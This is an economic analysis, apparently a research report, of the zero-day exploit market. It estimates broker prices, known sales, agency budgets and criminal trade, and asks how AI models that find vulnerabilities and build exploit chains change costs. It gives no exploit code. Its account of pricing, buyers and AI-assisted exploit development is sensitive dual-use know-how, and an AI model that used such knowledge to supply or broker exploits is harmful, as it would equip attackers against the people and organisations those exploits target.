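*Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) estimates that brokers' advertised prices grew about 44 percent a year, a rate that doubles prices in a little under two years. Paid prices grew at the same rate only if the ratio of paid to advertised prices stayed constant.

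The iPhone entries in the table rise more slowly. They go from Zerodium's standing price of $500,000 in late 2015 to Crowdfense's $7 million in spring 2024, a fourteenfold increase, or about 37 percent a year. Crowdfense's own top price rose from $3 million to $7 million in about five years, which is only 18 percent a year. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from switching to whichever broker advertises the highest price. Crowdfense's top phone prices have not changed since 2024, but Zerodium left old prices up for years, so Crowdfense may simply not have updated its list.

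The product also changed. The 2015 promotion accepted attacks that began when the victim opened a web page, while today's top prices are for "zero-click" attacks, which need no action by the victim. Dowd considers an attack through iMessage much more valuable than one through a browser, because the attacker doesn't have to entice anyone to a website. An iMessage attack is also generally harder to build, since a browser gives the attacker a programming language to use. The closest match to the 2015 product on Crowdfense's list is a one-click chain through Apple's Safari browser, at up to $3.5 million. That is seven times the 2015 price, an increase of about 26 percent a year. By this comparison, the move to zero-click attacks accounts for a factor of two in the fourteenfold rise.

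Harder targets explain a good part of the remaining sevenfold rise. Dowd says that a working chain now needs perhaps five parts, up from three, and that the whole chain fails if one part does. At a constant price per part, going from three to five would raise the total by two-thirds. General inflation adds about another third. To account for the rest, the price of each part must have roughly tripled, which is plausible given how difficult Dowd says some newer defences are to get around.

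He also says exploits don't last as long as they used to, because defenders catch more of them in use and software makers change their products more often, yet agencies are paying more for them. If prices are rising anyway, it is probably because fewer people can supply exploits or because buyers have fewer alternatives.

Price cuts are some of the best evidence that the lists follow supply, because a broker interested only in publicity would have little reason to lower a price. In September 2019 Zerodium lowered its price for a one-click iPhone chain, saying that iPhone exploits had flooded the market. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the security team of the EU's institutions, puts the iPhone cut at $500,000 and suggests that the price of Android exploits rose because Android's security was improving.

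Operation Zero is harder to judge. In late 2022 it offered three times Zerodium's price for an exploit against Signal, the encrypted messaging app. In *Russian 0day thirst traps*, the pseudonymous security researcher grugq inferred from the offer, with low to medium confidence, that Russia badly needed to read Ukrainian military messages and had failed to get an exploit through its usual suppliers. He reasoned that a premium for the risk of selling to Russia would have applied to every product, but only Signal's price was so far out of line.

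The argument became weaker a year later, when the firm advertised $20 million for any sufficiently good iPhone or Android exploit chain. Such an offer costs nothing until somebody delivers, and it gets a little-known broker into the news worldwide. According to SecurityWeek, Zelenyuk's explanation was that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their outdated lists suggested. Crowdfense's increase the next year partly supports him, but it only went to $7 million. CPO Magazine's *Russian Firm Looks to Corner the Market on Mobile Zero-Day Exploits* estimated that particularly good phone exploits generally sold for $1 million to $3 million and merely useful ones for the low hundreds of thousands. By that estimate, the $200,000 at the bottom of Operation Zero's range was closer to a normal price than the $20 million at the top.

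Most of the rise in phone exploit prices up to 2024 looks real, in the sense that brokers were asking for something scarcer and harder to make. The $20 million figure doesn't belong in any trend line, because ending the series with it would make the iPhone price grow about fortyfold in eight years, with nearly two-thirds of that total coming from one firm's announcement.

Advertised prices also vary widely between products. Crowdfense offers up to $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet firewall and up to $7 million for one against an iPhone, although a firewall can give access to a whole organisation. TrendAI compares Crowdfense's prices with the prizes at its own hacking contest, Pwn2Own, and finds that Crowdfense offers roughly 20 to 40 times as much for phone exploits but only two to five times as much for home router exploits. TrendAI concludes that router and firewall exploits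 are underpriced for the access they give. But their prices may be lower because they are easier to find, since a buyer won't pay $7 million for a firewall exploit if someone else can supply another for $100,000.

### What buyers have paid

The best-known payment is the one the FBI made in 2016 to get past the passcode of an iPhone 5C that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino shooters. The Washington Post reported in April 2021 that the FBI had paid Azimuth $900,000. Greenberg's 2012 Forbes article described another completed sale, in which a US government contractor paid $250,000 for an iPhone exploit. The grugq brokered that sale for a 15 percent commission.

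Software makers' rewards are also real payments, though for a different service. In 2022 Google paid $605,000, then its record, for a chain of five Android flaws, according to ForkLog. The table below compares these payments and two others with the closest advertised price at the time.

| Sale | Paid | Closest advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone exploit to a US contractor, 2012 | $250,000 | $100,000–$250,000 (Forbes) |
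| Adobe Reader exploit to Hacking Team, 2014 | $80,500 | $5,000–$30,000 (Forbes, 2012) |
| iPhone passcode bypass to the FBI, 2016 | $900,000 | $500,000 (Zerodium, remote takeover) |
| Five-flaw Android chain reported to Google, 2022 | $605,000 | $2.5 million (Zerodium) |
| Eight exploit components to Operation Zero, 2022–2025 | $162,500 on average | $200,000–$20 million (Operation Zero, 2023) |

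The comparisons don't give a standard discount for estimating paid prices from advertised ones. In two of the five rows, the buyer paid more than the advertised price. Hacking Team paid well over twice the top of the Forbes range for its Reader exploit, perhaps because the range was two years old or because the company bargained badly. The first row is a weak test because the $250,000 sale was probably one of the sources for the Forbes range.

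The FBI's payment was also above Zerodium's standing price, but the FBI had the phone and needed to get past the passcode, whereas Zerodium wanted to take over a phone remotely, which is usually harder. The FBI was also a final customer with one urgent case and few alternatives. Zerodium's price was what it would pay a researcher, before any markup for its own customers.

Google paid about a quarter of Zerodium's advertised maximum for an Android exploit chain. The researcher accepted less than a broker might have paid, but Google's payment didn't depend on the flaws staying secret. It is also unclear whether the chain would have met Zerodium's conditions for the top price.

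### Eight exploits and a $20 million offer

Williams's sales look like the clearest evidence that brokers exaggerate what they pay. Operation Zero, which SecurityWeek identifies as the buyer, had advertised up to $20 million for a phone exploit. It paid Williams $1.3 million for at least eight exploits, an average of at most $162,500 each, so its top advertised price was at least 123 times the average it paid.

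However, the two figures are for different products. The Department of Justice describes what Williams sold as exploit components, whereas the top of Operation Zero's range was for a complete chain that takes over a phone. Dividing $20 million by Dowd's five parts still gives $4 million per part, about 25 times what Williams got per component, but a part's price isn't a fixed share of the chain's price. Exploits are fragile, and making parts from different sources work together often takes a lot of engineering. A chain with one part missing may be useless, so a buyer may pay a lot for the last part it needs and little for one it already has. It is also unclear from public records whether all eight components were for phones.

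The average payment is more fairly compared with the bottom of the advertised range, since Operation Zero's announcement covered single parts as well as chains. It was about 19 percent below the $200,000 minimum. The journalist Kim Zetter reports that Williams's first contract, in 2022, was for about $240,000, which would have been just above the minimum the firm advertised a year later. At the contracts' maximum value of $4 million, the average would have been $500,000. The advertised minimum was therefore a fair guide to what the firm would agree to pay.

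Williams received about a third of the maximum. Staged payments could explain some of the shortfall, although it isn't known which payments weren't made or why.

A thief also has a poor bargaining position. Williams couldn't offer the components to Trenchant's usual customers or openly invite rival bids. He had no development costs to recover, so he could profit at almost any price. He couldn't provide exclusivity either, because Trenchant had built the components for the US government and its allies, who could keep using them. If one of those governments were caught using an exploit, the Russian copy would lose its value too.

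The case gives a good idea of what Operation Zero paid for stolen parts, but almost no idea of what it would have paid for a reliable, exclusive, zero-click iPhone chain. There is no public record of anyone selling the firm such a chain.

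## Estimating the size of the market

Any estimate of the exploit market's size depends first on which payments it counts. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) separates four things people pay for: a flaw, a component that puts the flaw to use, a complete exploit chain, and access to a target's information. He blames most of the confusion about the market on treating the four as one.

### Which payments to count

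The narrowest total covers raw exploit sales, in which a buyer pays for working code. A wider total adds development services, in which the buyer pays for engineers' time, and the widest adds spyware.

Maintenance can double the cost of an exploit. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million exploit chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, which adds up to $7.2 million over three years.

Development services are harder to separate out, because the American government gets most of its offensive tools through them. *From Chaos to Capability*, by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, reports on a meeting of thirty people from government, industry, universities and venture capital at Dartmouth College in October 2025. Under many of the contracts it describes, a company supplies engineers who build and manage a custom platform for an agency. An exploit written under such a contract may never be priced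 separately.

Spyware revenue is a poor guide to exploit sales. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), compiled with help from AI research agents from press reports, leaks and court records, puts Hacking Team's revenue at about $44.4 million from 70 government customers between 2003 and 2015. It also lists Hacking Team exploit deals from 2013 to 2015 totaling about $560,000, including Eugene Ching's consulting fee and a $95,000 purchase that apparently fell through. Even if only a quarter of the company's revenue came in those years, the deals would equal about 5 percent of its revenue for the period. NSO's revenue in 2020 was about $243 million, so if the market estimate included spyware, one company would dominate the total.

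Totals for spyware can also count the same sale twice. In 2015 NSO agreed to sell Pegasus to a reseller for $5.5 million, and the reseller's contract with Ghana's telecoms regulator was for $8 million. Someone adding up company revenues would record $13.5 million for a product that the customer had agreed to buy for $8 million. A larger overstatement could come from the compilation's entry for India, a package of Israeli weapons and intelligence equipment worth roughly $2 billion, of which Pegasus was only one part.

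China is hard to include in a dollar estimate of the market. The state gets many flaws free through its reporting rules, and its agencies often pay for completed break-ins instead of exploits. According to leaked records and an American indictment cited by Ellis, the hacking contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into and about $55,000 for Vietnam's economy ministry. i-Soon might have used a zero-day, an n-day or a stolen password. Winning flaws from the Tianfu Cup hacking contest go to the police, and its prize money fell from $1.88 million in 2021 to about $140,000 in 2023 and again in 2026, according to the compilation. The flaws may be as useful to the Chinese state as before, but they add almost nothing to a market total.

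For comparison with other trades, the most useful measure of the exploit market is the total that final buyers pay outside suppliers for exploits and their upkeep. A final buyer is one that uses the exploit or builds it into spyware. Counting only the sale to the final buyer avoids counting a broker's commission twice. This measure excludes spending on agencies' own staff, contractors who carry out operations, bug bounties and finished spyware.

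### What specialist firms could supply

Stefan Frei, research director of the American testing company NSS Labs, tried to count the exploits that specialist firms could supply. NSS Labs' *The Known Unknowns* (2013) concluded that half a dozen such firms could together offer more than 100 exploits a year. Krebs on Security (2013) names five: Endgame Systems, Exodus Intelligence, Netragard, ReVuln and VUPEN.

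Frei's report also gives an example of a subscription that provides 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each. At that price, 100 exploits would bring in $10 million a year. Paganini (2013), in *Zero-day vulnerability exploits, too precious commodities*, identifies the seller as Endgame and quotes the report's range of average prices, $40,000 to $160,000. At those prices, the total would be between $4 million and $16 million.

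The $10 million is a minimum for a few firms. Frei counted exploits using service brochures and public reports of what the firms could deliver, and the firms may have sold fewer. But he left out defence contractors and freelancers such as Toropov. A firm can also sell the same subscription to several customers. The report calls the exploits exclusive, but if four customers had each paid $2.5 million for the same 25, the seller would have earned $10 million. iTnews' *Ho-hum?* reports that the NSA bought a year's subscription to VUPEN's exploit service, though the agency blacked out the price when it released the contract.

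Frei's other well-known figure is that these firms' customers had at least 85 zero-day exploits available on any given day. He multiplied 100 exploits a year by 312 days, the security company Symantec's estimate of their average life. The result is a stock, so it depends heavily on how long exploits last. With the 6.9-year average that Ablon and Bogart later found, the same 100 exploits a year would build up to a stock of about 690.

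At one point Paganini's article presents a stock of exploits as a rate of sale, describing a market able to provide 85 exploits per day, which would be about 31,000 a year. At $100,000 each, that would turn a $10 million estimate into one of $3.1 billion. The article gives the figure correctly a few paragraphs later.

On the white market, the Zero Day Initiative and a similar programme run by Verisign published 1,026 flaws between 2010 and 2012. That is 342 a year, more than three times the number of exploits that Frei's firms could sell in a year. The number of flaws traded therefore gives little idea of the gray market's revenue.

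### What American agencies budget

Budgets are better evidence of how much buyers spend, although the useful public ones are all American. The US government set aside $25.1 million in its 2013 budget for the NSA to make "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities", according to Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries* (2013), which relayed a Washington Post story. The figure is a budgeted amount, though later accounts often say the agency spent it.

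The budget line probably doesn't cover all American buying. The word "additional" may mean the NSA had other money for the same purpose. A classified budget document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes the NSA's work on tools for breaking into networks, but the request covers only the national intelligence programme. Military-related spending is in a separate volume. If the $25.1 million comes from the same set of documents, it leaves out anything the NSA bought with military money. The CIA and the FBI also buy exploits.

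Agencies make many exploits themselves, and Techdirt reports that the NSA made most of the ones it used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* cites the leaked Vault 7 documents, which show that the CIA had purchased four (29 percent) of the 14 exploits it was using against Apple's iOS. This figure covers only one agency and one product, but there is very little public information on how many exploits agencies buy rather than make.

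The NSA's budget is hard to reconcile with Frei's estimate because it was two and a half times the value of his firms' whole output. According to the compilation, that budget of $25.1 million would have bought roughly 100 to 600 exploits at $40,000 to $250,000 each. Frei's firms could supply a little over 100 to all their customers combined. The NSA must have been buying from other suppliers, paying far more than $100,000 per exploit, or spending part of the money on upkeep. Defence contractors are the most likely other suppliers, because they don't need to advertise to an agency that already employs them.

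Few published totals for the whole trade can be traced to a source. One that can is a Reuters figure, relayed by Cyber Defense Magazine, that intelligence agencies and defence firms spend at least tens of millions of dollars a year on exploits alone. The figure is sound as a minimum, because the NSA's exploit budget by itself is $25.1 million. But it has no upper limit and predates most of the price rises for phone exploits, so it isn't an estimate of today's market.

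DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus report more recent figures for US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Its budget for "Cyber Weapon Payloads" was $160.75 million in fiscal 2025, with an estimated $98.6 million for fiscal 2026, a fall of 39 percent. Not all of this money buys exploits. The budget contains many services contracts, some of the money is for cheaper, more disposable tools, and a payload is usually the code that runs after an exploit has let the attacker in. Command documents separately earmark $52 million in 2025 for expert contract services for one task force, which DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus take as evidence that contractors sit alongside military operators.

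Exploits could make up 10 percent or 50 percent of Cyber Command's payload budget, which would put spending on them in fiscal 2026 anywhere from about $10 million to $49 million.

The growth in advertised prices is a poor basis for updating the NSA's 2013 budget of $25.1 million for buying exploits. At 44 percent a year, the rate that Dellago and colleagues estimated, the budget would reach about $2.9 billion in 13 years. That is more than twice the $1.2 billion spent on all offensive cyber capabilities in 2013, according to the World Economic Forum (2015). It also assumes that the NSA kept buying the same number of exploits as they became over a hundred times more expensive. An agency facing such prices would more likely write more of its own exploits or turn to n-days and stolen passwords. Inflation alone would raise the budget to only about $35 million.

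The World Economic Forum's article also discusses a proposal by Dan Geer, a security analyst, that the US government offer ten times as much as any other buyer for zero-days, as long as flaws in the software are rare enough for buying them to matter. The article multiplies the NSA's $25 million by ten and concludes that at least $250 million would be affordable. But to outbid everyone, the government would also have to buy the zero-days that other customers now buy, so the calculation should start from the size of the whole market.

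### What sellers take in

Another way to estimate the market is to look at what brokers pay for exploits before reselling them. The compilation reports that Zerodium spent $400,000 to $600,000 a month around 2015 and $1 million to $3 million a month around 2019, or $12 million to $36 million a year by the later date. These figures probably come from the company, since outsiders couldn't see its payments, and it had an interest in appearing active. Still, the upper figure isn't implausible, since it would have covered only 14 exploit chains at Zerodium's top price of $2.5 million.

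Zerodium appears to have closed in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek, so none of that money should be counted in today's total. Its researchers and customers may have gone elsewhere, but no public source shows how much of the business moved with them.

Crowdfense advertised a $10 million acquisition programme in 2018, $15 million in 2019 and $30 million in 2024. These figures are the most it was prepared to spend, over a period it didn't clearly define, and nobody outside the company knows how much it has paid. At its top iPhone price of $7 million, $30 million would buy four complete exploit chains.

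Operation Zero's known purchases are far smaller. It paid Peter Williams $1.3 million over about three years, or a little over $400,000 a year. It must have had other suppliers, but the payments to Williams don't indicate how many. The United States sanctioned the firm in February 2026, which should make it harder for Western researchers to sell to it.

Brokers' commissions make little difference to the market's size. Ellis quotes Maor Shwartz, who ran an exploit brokerage, as saying he charged 17 percent when the buyer was a company and 15 percent when it was a government. If a researcher receives $1 million and a government pays 15 percent on top, the government spends $1.15 million. Uncertainty about the number of sales affects the estimate much more.

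The sale prices of whole companies point to a larger market. In 2018 the defence contractor L3, now L3Harris, bought Azimuth and its sister firm Linchpin Labs, which together became Trenchant. The compilation gives a base price of about $200 million and a possible further payment of up to $32 million, but its stated total of up to $313 million is more than the sum of the two. Kudu Dynamics, another American firm in the offensive business, sold for $300 million in cash, according to DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus.

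If buyers pay two to four times a firm's annual revenue to acquire it, Azimuth and Linchpin would have had combined revenue of $50 million to $100 million a year, based on the $200 million base price, and Kudu would have had $75 million to $150 million. Their total, $125 million to $250 million, is 12 to 25 times Frei's estimate for the boutique firms.

Some of this must be revenue from services, and the multiple is a guess. An acquirer also pays for employees with security clearances and for the chance of future contracts. Elastic's $234 million purchase of Endgame in 2019 is even less useful, because by then Endgame had mostly switched to defending computers. Even so, if only a fifth of the revenue implied by the other two deals came from exploits, those firms would have been selling $25 million to $50 million worth a year, so a worldwide total of $10 million looks far too low.

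### The criminal market

Criminals trade many more exploits than governments do, but most are n-days and cost far less. The most careful measurement is in Luca Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017). Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity and gaining access to a prominent Russian forum, which he calls RuMarket. He then examined exploit adverts posted between July 2010 and April 2017, excluding sellers the forum had banned or reported as cheats.

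He found 38 packages containing 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software. The average package cost $2,417, and the median was $1,500. One copy of every package would have cost about $92,000, less than governments and their suppliers were paying for a single good exploit.

Sellers could sell each package many times, and outsiders could not see how often they did. Packages received an average of 44 replies. If every reply had been a sale at the average price, sales on the forum would have totaled about $4 million over the period, or $600,000 a year. Six of the packages were exploit kits, ready-made servers that attack visitors' browsers, which sellers rented out for an average of $694 for two or three weeks. If all six had operated at once, each with 50 customers renewing throughout the year, rentals would have added about $4.3 million a year.

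However, these sums don't belong in a zero-day total, because Allodi deliberately left zero-days out of his main data, which covers exploits for publicly identified vulnerabilities. In a preliminary sample of 50 posts, he found 19 adverts. Only one offered a zero-day, and there was no sign that anyone bought it. RuMarket was also only one forum, although several of the most widely used attack kits of the time were sold there.

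In *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, a study for Trend Micro, Fuentes and Ding describe a later shift from selling individual exploits to other ways of making money from them, including subscriptions. Multiplying the number of adverts by an average price therefore gives a poorer estimate than it once did, because a subscription may cover many exploits, each of which may go to many subscribers.

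The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied adverts for zero-days posted on criminal forums and similar sites between January and October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32 percent of the offers, the website software WordPress for 15 percent, Linux for 7 percent and macOS for 2 percent, according to Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*. Most of the WordPress offers were for add-ons by other developers, which are generally much easier to attack than an iPhone. Some deals closed within six hours.

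BI.ZONE also found that 77 percent of the vulnerabilities on sale had never received a public description, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Criminals may keep a large stock of genuine zero-days, or many of the sellers may have had nothing to sell, since a vulnerability that doesn't exist would also have no public description. Antipov notes that the researchers offer no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims.

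At least some of the offers are probably genuine. In February 2026 the security firm ZeroFox reported that a seller it considered credible was advertising a zero-day for Kerio Connect, an email server. Asking prices can be well above those on the forum Allodi studied. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), published in May, includes an exploit for the website software Joomla at $80,000.

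Assuming ten offers a month, or 120 a year, gives a rough range for criminal zero-day sales. If a quarter of them sell once for $40,000, criminals spend $1.2 million a year. If half sell for $50,000, they spend $3 million, and if all sell for $80,000, they spend $9.6 million. Private deals would add to this, but they would have to be many times larger than the visible trade to rival government spending. Criminals can do a great deal of damage with cheap exploits, so the size of this segment does not measure the harm.

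### A worked estimate for today

The estimate below starts from the number of people who can produce exploits for widely used products. DeSombre Bernsen puts that number in the low hundreds worldwide and the time per exploit at six to eighteen months. The columns do not combine every extreme value, because the resulting range would be too wide to be useful.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
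| People regularly producing such exploits | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| Months of work per exploit | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| Exploits finished each year | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share sold to outside buyers | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Exploits sold each year | 40 | 100 | 240 |
| Average price to a final buyer | $750,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Buyers per exploit, each paying that price | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Sales before maintenance | $30 million | $150 million | $960 million |
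| Added for maintenance | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Gray-market sales | $37.5 million | $200 million | $1.44 billion |
| Criminal zero-day sales | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million |
| **Total per year** | **$39 million** | **$203 million** | **$1.45 billion** |

The share sold to outside buyers is higher than the CIA's 29 percent because many countries have far fewer staff than the CIA or NSA and must buy more of what they use. The low price is a little over twice the cost of 18 months' labour at Ablon and Bogart's rates, to allow for failed searches and middlemen. The central price of $1 million is a judgement, well above the $162,500 average that Williams received for stolen components and somewhat below the $1.4 million per part that Crowdfense's top iPhone price implies for a five-part chain. The maintenance percentages correspond to roughly nine, twelve and eighteen months of upkeep in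 Ellis's example.

Buyers' budgets provide a check. If the NSA's purchases have only kept pace with inflation, Cyber Command spends a tenth of its 2026 payload budget on exploits, and American agencies make 80 percent of the world's purchases, then worldwide purchases total about $56 million. The 80 percent figure comes from the grugq, a broker who told Forbes that American buyers provided about that share of his revenue, though his customers may not be typical.

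The high estimate, about $890 million, assumes that the NSA's purchases grew 18 percent a year, like Crowdfense's top phone price, that half of Cyber Command's larger 2025 budget also went on exploits, and that American agencies made only a third of all purchases. The budgets suggest that $39 million is too low and that $1.45 billion is probably too high. They are little help in estimating foreign purchases. The compilation contains no confirmed exploit purchase by Iran or North Korea, for example, though press reports regularly describe both as customers.

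Labour costs suggest a lower total. The central column has 100 exploits for sale, each representing a year's work. That labour would cost $21 million at Ablon and Bogart's rates, and final buyers would be paying nearly ten times as much. Salaries in the trade have presumably risen a lot since 2017, and the revenue also has to pay for testers, maintenance engineers, middlemen and people who find nothing. Scarce experts can also charge far more than their time costs. But if so large a mark-up is implausible, the true figure is nearer $100 million than $200 million.

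Google's count of zero-days in use is a looser check on the number of sales. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) recorded 90 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited as zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Some of the attackers will have found the flaws themselves, and Google can't count attacks that nobody detected. A market of 100 exploits a year is consistent with these figures. The estimate of 240 could be right only if most purchased exploits went unused or undetected.

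Changing the average price alone can change the total about tenfold. With everything else in the central column unchanged, Williams's average of $162,500 gives gray-market sales of about $33 million, while an average of $2 million gives $400 million. Public records contain too few completed sales to narrow that range, and those sales seldom involve the best phone exploits.

The number of exploits sold can have a similar effect, but only if several assumptions change together. With 150 producers, 18 months per exploit and the CIA's 29 percent, outside buyers get 29 exploits a year. With 300 producers, six months and 60 percent, they get 360. The estimates of the number of producers and the time per exploit come from interviews published in 2025 and describe human work, so they are the assumptions AI is most likely to invalidate.

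Extra customers add less to the size of the market than they might seem to. Toropov charged about a third as much for a non-exclusive copy as for exclusive rights, so ten non-exclusive customers would together pay only a little over three times what one exclusive customer pays.

The choice of what to count can also change the estimate by a factor of ten. Including NSO's 2020 revenue would more than double the central total. Adding the $1.2 billion for American offensive capabilities in 2013 and a recent $1 billion increase for military cyber operations, which DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus mention, would raise the central total to about $2.4 billion, nearly twelve times as much. Most of the added money would be for staff, services and operations, so the larger total would be a poor measure of what buyers pay for zero-days.

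## Allowing for AI that finds vulnerabilities

The central estimate of about $200 million a year is based on the assumption that a few hundred people make all the exploits for major products and spend months on each one. That assumption stopped being safe in 2026. AI systems now find serious flaws in browsers and operating systems, sometimes for less than $100 of computing, and researchers working with them have built a complete exploit chain in under a week. Software makers, rival attackers and the buyers themselves have similar tools, and how they use them also affects what an exploit is worth, so exploits will not necessarily be almost free soon.

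### Which way AI pushes price and volume

When vulnerabilities are cheaper to find, sellers can produce more exploits, so prices should fall and sales should rise. Total spending grows only if sales rise by a larger factor than prices fall. For example, if the price halves and sales triple, buyers spend 50% more.

AI also makes rediscovery more likely, because teams that point similar models at the same code will tend to find the same flaws. If rediscovery leads to a patch, the buyer loses the exploit sooner, as also happens when the software maker finds and fixes flaws faster. Suppose an exploit is worth $10,000 a month to a buyer who wants access to a target for five years.

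| Monthly chance of losing the exploit | Expected life | Most the buyer would pay for one | Exploits needed over five years | Most the buyer would spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 months | $500,000 | 1.2 | $600,000 |
| 10% | 10 months | $100,000 | 6 | $600,000 |
| 20% | 5 months | $50,000 | 12 | $600,000 |

The price falls by 90 percent between the top and bottom rows, but the buyer needs ten times as many exploits, so the most it would spend stays the same. Shorter lifespans therefore shrink the market only when exploits cost too much to replace. If each one costs $60,000 to make, nobody can profitably supply this buyer once the monthly risk reaches 20 percent. For the trade to continue, production costs have to fall roughly as fast as lifespans.

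Better defence can also push some prices up. A software maker can use AI to rewrite old code and remove a whole class of flaw, and an exploit that still works afterwards has fewer competitors. Ellis says software makers who once needed two years for such a change now finish it in months.

Finally, buyers who can make exploits with AI need outside suppliers less. This lowers both prices and sales, so the market as measured here could shrink even while agencies use more exploits.

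### Firefox, Chrome and WordPress

Firefox offers a rough before-and-after comparison. The AI company Anthropic first ran its Claude Opus 4.6 model on nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code for two weeks. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, and 22 described real vulnerabilities. Mozilla later credited Anthropic's stronger model, Mythos Preview, with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some of the improvement came from Mozilla's own engineers, who had connected the model to an automated system that ran tests, discarded duplicates and tracked each fix.

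Mythos Preview is also much better at writing exploits. According to the security training organisation SANS, it produced 181 working exploits for Firefox vulnerabilities in internal tests, compared with two for the previous best model.

In August, the security firm XBOW built an exploit chain closer to what governments buy. Its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to combine three previously unknown flaws so that opening a web page in Chrome would run an attacker's code on Windows. The work took six days after months of preparation and cost about $40,000 in AI charges, and Google paid its top reward of $250,000, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). XBOW's first Chrome chain had taken two months. AI agents searched the code and drafted the exploits, while people chose the targets, challenged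 the results and decided which parts to join.

One of the researchers, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, estimates that before such models a chain like this took four people six to nine months. At the labour rates in Ablon and Bogart's RAND study, that would have cost $420,000 to $630,000, well above a $250,000 reward. The same reward now leaves a large profit on $40,000 and a week's work. AI therefore makes it more attractive to report a chain to Google, and once someone reports a chain, nobody else can use it for long. Crowdfense's advertised maximum for a Chrome exploit is still twelve times Google's reward, though few sellers would get that maximum.

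Easier targets cost far less to search. Searchlight Cyber, a security firm, spent about $25 and ten hours of computing to find a flaw that gave control of WordPress websites, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. The price in the title of the firm's own account, *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), isn't a fair comparison, because brokers' prices are normally maximums and the $25 doesn't include the time of the people who designed the search. Two other firms reproduced the attack before Searchlight published the details, while website owners were still installing the fix. Those firms already knew there was a flaw to look for, so their work is better evidence of how quickly AI can turn a patch into an n-day exploit than of independent rediscovery.

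Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports an even lower figure. Xint, which sells automated bug-finding, tested seven public models on one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An early attempt took 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. A newer model found it for $43 in July, and by September the cost was $4.24. But Xint already knew the flaw was there, and someone hunting for an unknown flaw also has to pay for the searches that find nothing.

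The newest models are even cheaper to use, but they have limits. The testing firm Irregular has models try to break into real software and hardware in which it has planted no flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in mobile systems, and that its successful runs cost substantially less. But it failed most of the medium and hard tasks, and neither model solved any in the top category.

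### Twice as many flaws, a third more zero-day attacks

Zero-day use has grown much more slowly in 2026 than the discovery of vulnerabilities, which suggests that easier discovery does not lead directly to attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that public disclosures more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed this year.

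Zero-day exploitation rose from an average of eight vulnerabilities a month in 2025 to eleven in 2026. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. If those totals include the zero-days, n-day exploitation rose from about three vulnerabilities a month to between six and seven. Google suggests that attackers are using AI to study patches and published details, which would make n-days quicker to exploit.

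If an n-day exploit is available within days of a patch, an attacker whose targets update slowly has less reason to buy a zero-day. This matters less to an agency trying to enter one fully updated phone.

Some of the flaws that AI finds are serious. Half of those that Google attributes to AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google thinks the difference is largely due to where research teams point their AI agents. It also warns that public records undercount AI discoveries because there is no standard label for them. An AI agent found one flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers targeted it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week.

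### What a genuine finding costs

In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro offer a formula for comparing AI bug-finding campaigns. It counts the cost of checking the reports as well as the cost of running the model:

cost per validated finding = (generation + validation) / (candidates × share that are genuine)

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports of possible flaws for $5,000, each report costs $100 to validate, and 10 percent prove genuine. The 100 genuine findings then cost $105,000, or $1,050 each. If automation cuts validation to $10 per report, the total falls to $15,000, or $150 per finding. Making the model free but leaving validation at $100 would save only $50 per finding. The largest savings come from checking reports more cheaply or producing fewer false ones.

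Anthropic's first Firefox campaign had a higher success rate than this example, with 22 accepted vulnerabilities from 112 reports (19.6 percent). Anthropic hasn't published the campaign's cost, so Pesoli and colleagues use illustrative figures of $5,000 to $20,000 for running the model and $5,600 to $56,000 for validating the reports. The total comes to roughly $480 to $3,450 per accepted vulnerability.

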